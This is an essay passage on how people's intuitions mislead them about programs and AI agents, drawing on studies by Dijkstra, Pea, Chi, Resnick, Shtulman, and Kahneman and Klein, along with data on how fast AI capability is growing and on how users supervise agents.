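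Dijkstra used a puzzle to illustrate what he wanted in place of intuition. The puzzle is whether 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, can cover the 62 squares left when two opposite corners are cut off an 8 × 8 board. Checking every arrangement would take an enormous amount of work. But if we colour the board like a chessboard, each domino covers one black and one white square. The missing corners are the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, so no arrangement can work. Dijkstra wanted students to reason about programs this way, proving things about every possible run from the program's text alone. In his proposed first-year course, teachers would rename "true" and "false" as "black" and "white" to cut the link with intuition, and no computer on campus would be able to run the students' programs.

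Denning (1989) published the talk in *Teaching Computing Science*, with replies from seven computer scientists. Parnas, who had made much the same point about small changes in software, noted that older technology isn't always smooth either, because a slight change in frequency can make a structure resonate and collapse. Richard Hamming said that the telephone network was enormously complex before electronic computers existed. William Scherlis thought that designers of large systems deliberately give them a "coarse continuity", so that a small new requirement usually needs only a little work. If he is right, users are often correct to expect software to change smoothly.

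Other replies were about method. Richard Karp wrote that mathematicians discover things by trial and error, using pictures and analogies. Terry Winograd asked how anyone could write a formal specification for a drawing program without imagining a person using it, for example someone who drags the cursor out of the window halfway through drawing a rectangle. Dijkstra answered that there were two separate problems. Formal methods were for making sure that a program met its specification. Whether people would like such a program was the "pleasantness problem", a matter for psychology and experiment. This division is sensible, but Dijkstra conceded a good deal by making it, because someone still has to judge whether the specification is good.

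Dijkstra said that hundreds of first-year students had successfully taken such a course every year since the early 1980s. He gave no scores and no comparison with students taught another way.

### The hidden mind in the computer

Dijkstra's fines targeted a real mistake. In 1986 the psychologist Roy Pea argued that beginners make similar errors in different programming languages because of what he called a "superbug", the belief that a hidden mind in the computer understands what they meant. Suppose a program's first line tells the computer to print "hello" if the size is 10, and the next lines count the size up from 1 to 10. Some students expect "hello" to appear when the count reaches 10, as if the computer had kept the request in mind. But the computer checks the first line only once, before the counting starts. Other students leave out steps that seem obvious, as they could when giving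 directions to a friend. Pea thought these students were applying habits from conversation, where the listener fills in the gaps, and doubted they would say the computer had a mind if asked.

Teachers often try to correct this with a notional machine, an idea that Benedict du Boulay and two colleagues described in 1981. It is a simplified computer that does only what the commands of a programming language require, and students can see every step. A teacher may, for example, draw each variable as a labelled box with one number in it. The program puts 2 in box A, copies A into box B, and then puts 3 in A. A student who reads these lines as algebra may think that B is now 3 as well, but one who follows the boxes can see that it is still 2. But the boxes can also mislead students, some of whom think that A contains both 2 and 3 because a real box can hold several things.

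The psychologist Richard Mayer had tested something similar in the 1970s. Before reading a programming manual, some beginners saw a model in which the computer's memory was an erasable scoreboard, its input a ticket window, and the program a shopping list with a pointer to the current line. They did better than other beginners on problems unlike those in the manual, though not on problems that closely resembled its examples. Seeing the model after the manual helped much less. This is evidence against Dijkstra's ban on familiar comparisons, at least when each part of the comparison matches something specific the machine does. A post in Communications of the ACM also calls his position wrong and cites a growing body of research on teaching computing through metaphor.

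Language models have made the superbug harder to teach against, because they often do work out what people meant. A programmer who has learned to spell everything out can tell an AI agent to "tidy up this report" and get roughly what she wanted. But the model has only its training and the text and files it receives. If she expects it to know, without being told, which client the report must not offend, she is making the same mistake as Pea's students. The rule to spell everything out, which was right for traditional programming, is partly wrong for language models, and people who learned it thoroughly may take longer to adjust.

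### Teaching the category first

To explain why some mistakes survive good teaching, the psychologist Michelene Chi (2013), in *Two Kinds and Four Sub-Types of Misconceived Knowledge, Ways to Change It*, separates inaccurate beliefs from beliefs that put a thing in the wrong category. Believing that a whale is the size of a salmon is inaccurate, while believing that it is a fish puts it in the wrong category. Teachers can usually correct inaccurate beliefs by contradicting them. In one of Chi's studies, eight students thought that blood travels in a single loop and picks up oxygen in the heart. After reading a text and explaining it to themselves, five understood that there are two loops and that the lungs supply the oxygen.

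Contradicting someone works badly when they have made a category mistake, because it leaves the category in place. In *Barriers to Conceptual Change in Learning Science Concepts*, Chi gives a way to tell a category mistake from an ordinary false belief. "A dog is purple" is false, but "a dog is an hour long" is nonsense, and so is its denial, "a dog is not an hour long". Telling someone that the AI isn't on this server may only send them to look on the next one, like Ryle's visitor, who went from college to college looking for the university.

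Chi thinks students misunderstand electric current because they think of it as a substance. They say it comes out of the battery and the first bulb uses some of it up, leaving less for the second. She classes current as a process in which many parts of a system act at once with no single cause, and most people have no category for such processes.

Slotta and Chi (1996), in *Understanding Constraint-Based Processes*, tested whether learning the category first would help 22 undergraduates with no university science understand electricity. In a session of about two hours, the experimental group read 25 pages, with moving simulations, about air expanding in a cylinder and one liquid spreading through another. The text never mentioned electricity. It explained that such processes have no clear chain of cause and effect, involve a system moving towards equilibrium, combine many small independent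 events, and continue even at equilibrium. The control group read an ordinary text on gases and fluids. Both groups then studied the same textbook passages on electricity, from which the researchers had removed the usual comparison with flowing water.

Before and after the training, both groups answered eight questions about simple circuits, such as whether a bulb would dim when a switch connected a second one. Scores rose by 29% in the experimental group and 8% in the control group (p = 0.017). The trained students also largely stopped describing current as a substance, and nearly all of that change came from those who had done well on a test of the training material.

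The result is impressive for four hours' work, but the experiment was small and the final test came straight after the reading. Students may have talked differently partly because they had just picked up new vocabulary, though that doesn't easily explain why they got more circuits right. A 2006 journal article on the training is not a second confirmation, because it reports the same work from the 1990s, as Slotta explains in an account published by SERC (2010). Other researchers tried the method on third- and fourth-year engineering students in *Repairing Student Misconceptions Using Ontology Training*, and the results for heat transfer were disappointing. The researchers suggested that the students' earlier courses on heat transfer may have interfered with the training, or that the test questions may not have measured understanding well.

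Ayush Gupta, David Hammer and Edward Redish objected in 2010 that physicists also talk about current and energy as if they were substances when it suits them, and describe them differently when it doesn't. On that view, an expert has several categories and knows when to use each. This seems closer to what someone dealing with AI needs. The manufacturer with the duplicate orders would gain little by replacing the object model with the control model if the next fault were a corrupted file.

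### Traffic jams with nobody in charge

Mitchel Resnick of MIT studied a related habit, which he called the centralised mindset. In *Turtles, Termites, and Traffic Jams* (1994), he argued that when people see an orderly pattern, they assume that somebody is directing it or that something specific caused it. For example, they assume that a flock of birds is following a leader, or that a traffic jam has an accident at the front.

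He gave school students StarLogo, a programming language for writing rules for hundreds of simulated creatures or cars. Two students built a one-lane road where each car slowed down if another was close ahead and otherwise sped up. They included a radar trap, and jams formed near it. When they removed the trap, jams still formed, because the cars were unevenly spaced and each car that braked made the one behind it brake. The students were also surprised that the jam moved backwards while every car in it moved forwards. A jam remains the same jam while the cars in it change, as a company remains the same company when its staff leave.

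Unlike people who only read about a traffic simulation, people who build one know firsthand that none of its rules specifies a jam, because they wrote them all. But Resnick followed a few students closely and had no comparison group. His work shows that people can learn to explain a pattern without assuming a leader caused it. It doesn't show how many will, or whether they will still do it a year later in a meeting about a late delivery.

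### What remains of the old intuition

People who learn a scientific theory may still keep the intuition it contradicts. In a study published in 2012, Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel asked 150 university students to judge 200 scientific statements as quickly as they could. Science and everyday intuition agreed on some statements and conflicted on others. Shtulman and Young give the examples "bricks have weight" and "bubbles have weight" in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*. Both are true, but people were slower and less accurate on statements like the second, where intuition conflicts with science. Shtulman and Valcarcel found this in all ten subjects they tested, from astronomy to genetics. They had described the influence of discarded theories in a 2011 conference paper, *Ghosts of Theories Past*. In a passage quoted in Occidental College's *Science Fact or Fiction*,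 Shtulman wrote that scientific knowledge "serves to mask, rather than replace, one's initial intuitions".

The intuition that moving things are alive is especially relevant to machines. Young children often judge life by movement, and Shtulman and Harrington (2016) describe experiments in which adults under time pressure partly reverted to this. They were slower and less accurate at recognizing plants as alive than animals, and had more trouble with lifeless things that move, such as comets and rivers, than with brooms and towels. One experiment included biology professors, who also hesitated over plants, though less than students did.

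The delays are fractions of a second, which rarely matter to someone writing a report. They could matter to an operator who has moments to decide whether a stopped machine is safe, or to anyone too tired to check a first impression. These experiments were about science, and nobody seems to have run the same test on statements such as "a new copy of a faulty program will also be faulty". If the pattern holds for such statements, training will improve people's considered answers sooner than their quick ones, so safety procedures should give people time to think or not depend on their intuition.

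### Do children start with a better category?

People who grow up with robots and chatbots may have less to unlearn. In a 2012 study by Peter Kahn and colleagues, 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 spent about 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot controlled by hidden operators. An experimenter then interrupted a game and put Robovie in a cupboard while it protested that it was afraid of the dark. Afterwards, 60% said that Robovie had feelings, and 54% thought it had been wrong to put it in the cupboard. When asked whether Robovie was alive, 38% described it as something between living and not living. Kahn and his colleagues have suggested that children may be forming a new category that is neither living thing nor artefact.

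In 2023 Teresa Flanagan and colleagues asked children aged 4 to 11 about two machines that many of them had at home, Amazon's Alexa voice assistant and the Roomba vacuum cleaner. The children thought Alexa had more human-like thoughts and feelings than the Roomba, although only the Roomba moves around. They also thought it was wrong to hit or yell at either one. So children don't seem to distinguish between machines simply by sorting them into things and people.

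It is less clear whether children have a category in Chi's sense, one that tells them what to expect. A child who calls Robovie "in between" may have a new idea or may just be unsure. A useful category would let the child predict, for example, that two Alexas in different houses will make the same mistake. Even if today's children form such a category, they will have based it on voice assistants that waited for a command, and they may have to revise it for agents that act without one.

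### When can anyone trust a quick judgement?

Daniel Kahneman became known for showing how intuition fails, and Gary Klein for studying firefighters and others whose intuition works. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they looked for where they disagreed but ended up agreeing on two conditions for trusting an intuition. The environment must offer cues that are reliably connected with what happens next, and the person must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those cues. A nurse on a ward for premature babies can meet both conditions, but someone who picks shares usually can't meet the first, however long they practise. Kahneman and Klein warned against judging an intuition by how confident it feels, because people feel equally confident whether or not the conditions are met.

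Much of a programmer's work meets the conditions for developing reliable intuitions. The language's rules rarely change, the same code usually does the same thing, and an error often shows up within seconds. After a few years she may sense that a loop is wrong before she can explain why. Her intuition that a program is secure deserves less trust, because a break-in that proves her wrong may come five years later or never.

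An official who decides which benefit claims to investigate has fairly stable cues as long as the rules and the claimants stay much the same. But her feedback is poor, because she learns whether she was right only about the claims she investigates. If she never investigates claims in neat handwriting, she won't discover the frauds among them. Feedback can also be false. Post Office investigators might have taken each guilty plea to false accounting as proof that Horizon's figures were right, when some sub-postmasters had pleaded guilty to avoid a charge of theft.

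How well the user of an AI agent can retrain her intuitions depends on the task. If the agent writes code and a good set of tests checks it, she gets quick feedback. If it summarizes 40 documents she hasn't read, she gets almost none, and fluent wording is a poor cue to the summary's accuracy. The cues that predict a good result can also change whenever the company replaces the model.

An experiment by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, shows how badly feedback can fail even for experts. In 2025 Joel Becker and colleagues had 16 experienced programmers carry out 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. The programmers expected AI to make them 24% faster. Tasks took 19% longer when they could use it, yet afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster. They could see whether their code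 worked, but not how long the same task would have taken without AI. The tools have improved since then, so the slowdown is probably out of date. Programmers may still misjudge how much AI helps them, because they still can't see how long a task would have taken without it.

### Eight times in a year

The best-known measure of the pace of AI is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a person two hours. If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows in a year by a factor of

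2^(12/d).

Something that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year (2³ = 8). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives a doubling time of roughly four months, and the UK's AI Security Institute found 4.2 months for a stricter version of the measure that requires success 80% of the time. Other periods and methods give other rates.

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Growth in a year |
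|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), for models since 2024 | about 17 times |
| 4 months | Anthropic's estimate, close to the AI Security Institute's | 8 times |
| 7 months | METR's earlier trend for 2019 to 2025 | about 3 times |

If someone learned a year ago that an agent could manage about half of her two-hour tasks, then at the middle rate, today's agent would manage about half of her 16-hour tasks. If she relied on her old impression, she would underestimate the length of task it can handle by a factor of eight.

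Such numbers are less exact than they look. METR says its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, a level the best models have reached. In March 2026 it corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%, or little more than a month's progress if horizons double every four months. The tasks are mostly about software and have clear measures of success, unlike much office work. The horizon also doesn't measure how long an agent can be left alone, since a model fails half the tasks at its horizon. And someone whose impression of task length is out of date by a factor of eight can still be right about other things, such as a model's habit of agreeing with its user.

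The models themselves change quickly too. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many test results into a capabilities index and finds that the top model has kept its place for a median of about seven weeks. Someone who always switched to the top model would have to get used to a new one about seven times a year. Most people don't do this, though a company may switch models for them. A new leader may also be only slightly better than the old one.

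People also tend to underestimate exponential growth. In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index that rose from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years and asked what it would be five years later. It would pass 20,000 if the pattern continued, but most answers were far too low. People's intuitions about AI may therefore lag even when they know that AI is improving fast. Using a calculator corrects this particular error better than practice does.

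### What survives a new model

People won't have to relearn everything every seven weeks if some facts about these systems stay the same. Copies of a model with the same weights will probably share its blind spots. An agent can do damage only through the tools and permissions that people give it or that it manages to obtain. A fluent answer is weak evidence of a correct one. These regularities come from how people build and run AI systems, so they should last longer than a list of what the current model is bad at, though not necessarily forever. Dijkstra, for example, treated writing an algorithm as the only way to program a computer. *On the difficulty of really considering a radical novelty* argued that programming with networks was another way, and itself a radical novelty. Anyone who had followed Dijkstra's advice perfectly would have had to start again when trained networks replaced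 written rules.

There is some evidence that regular users change how they supervise agents. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic examined sessions with its programming agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have learned to intervene when something looks wrong instead of checking every step, and they can use the same method with the next model.

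The figures don't show whether experienced users interrupted at the right moments, or whether the mistakes they let through were harmless. People who run 750 sessions also differ from beginners in other ways, and may have been better at supervising from the start. Drivers who used Autopilot for a month also changed their behaviour, but they had learned how to satisfy the warning system.

Users can get better feedback by keeping a set of tasks with answers they have already checked and trying them on each new model. This takes an hour or two and would catch a large change, such as an assistant that has become worse at delivery dates. It will usually miss rare faults, since a model that gets one task in a hundred wrong will pass ten in a row about 90% of the time. Even a model that gets one in four wrong has about a 6% chance of passing all ten (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056).
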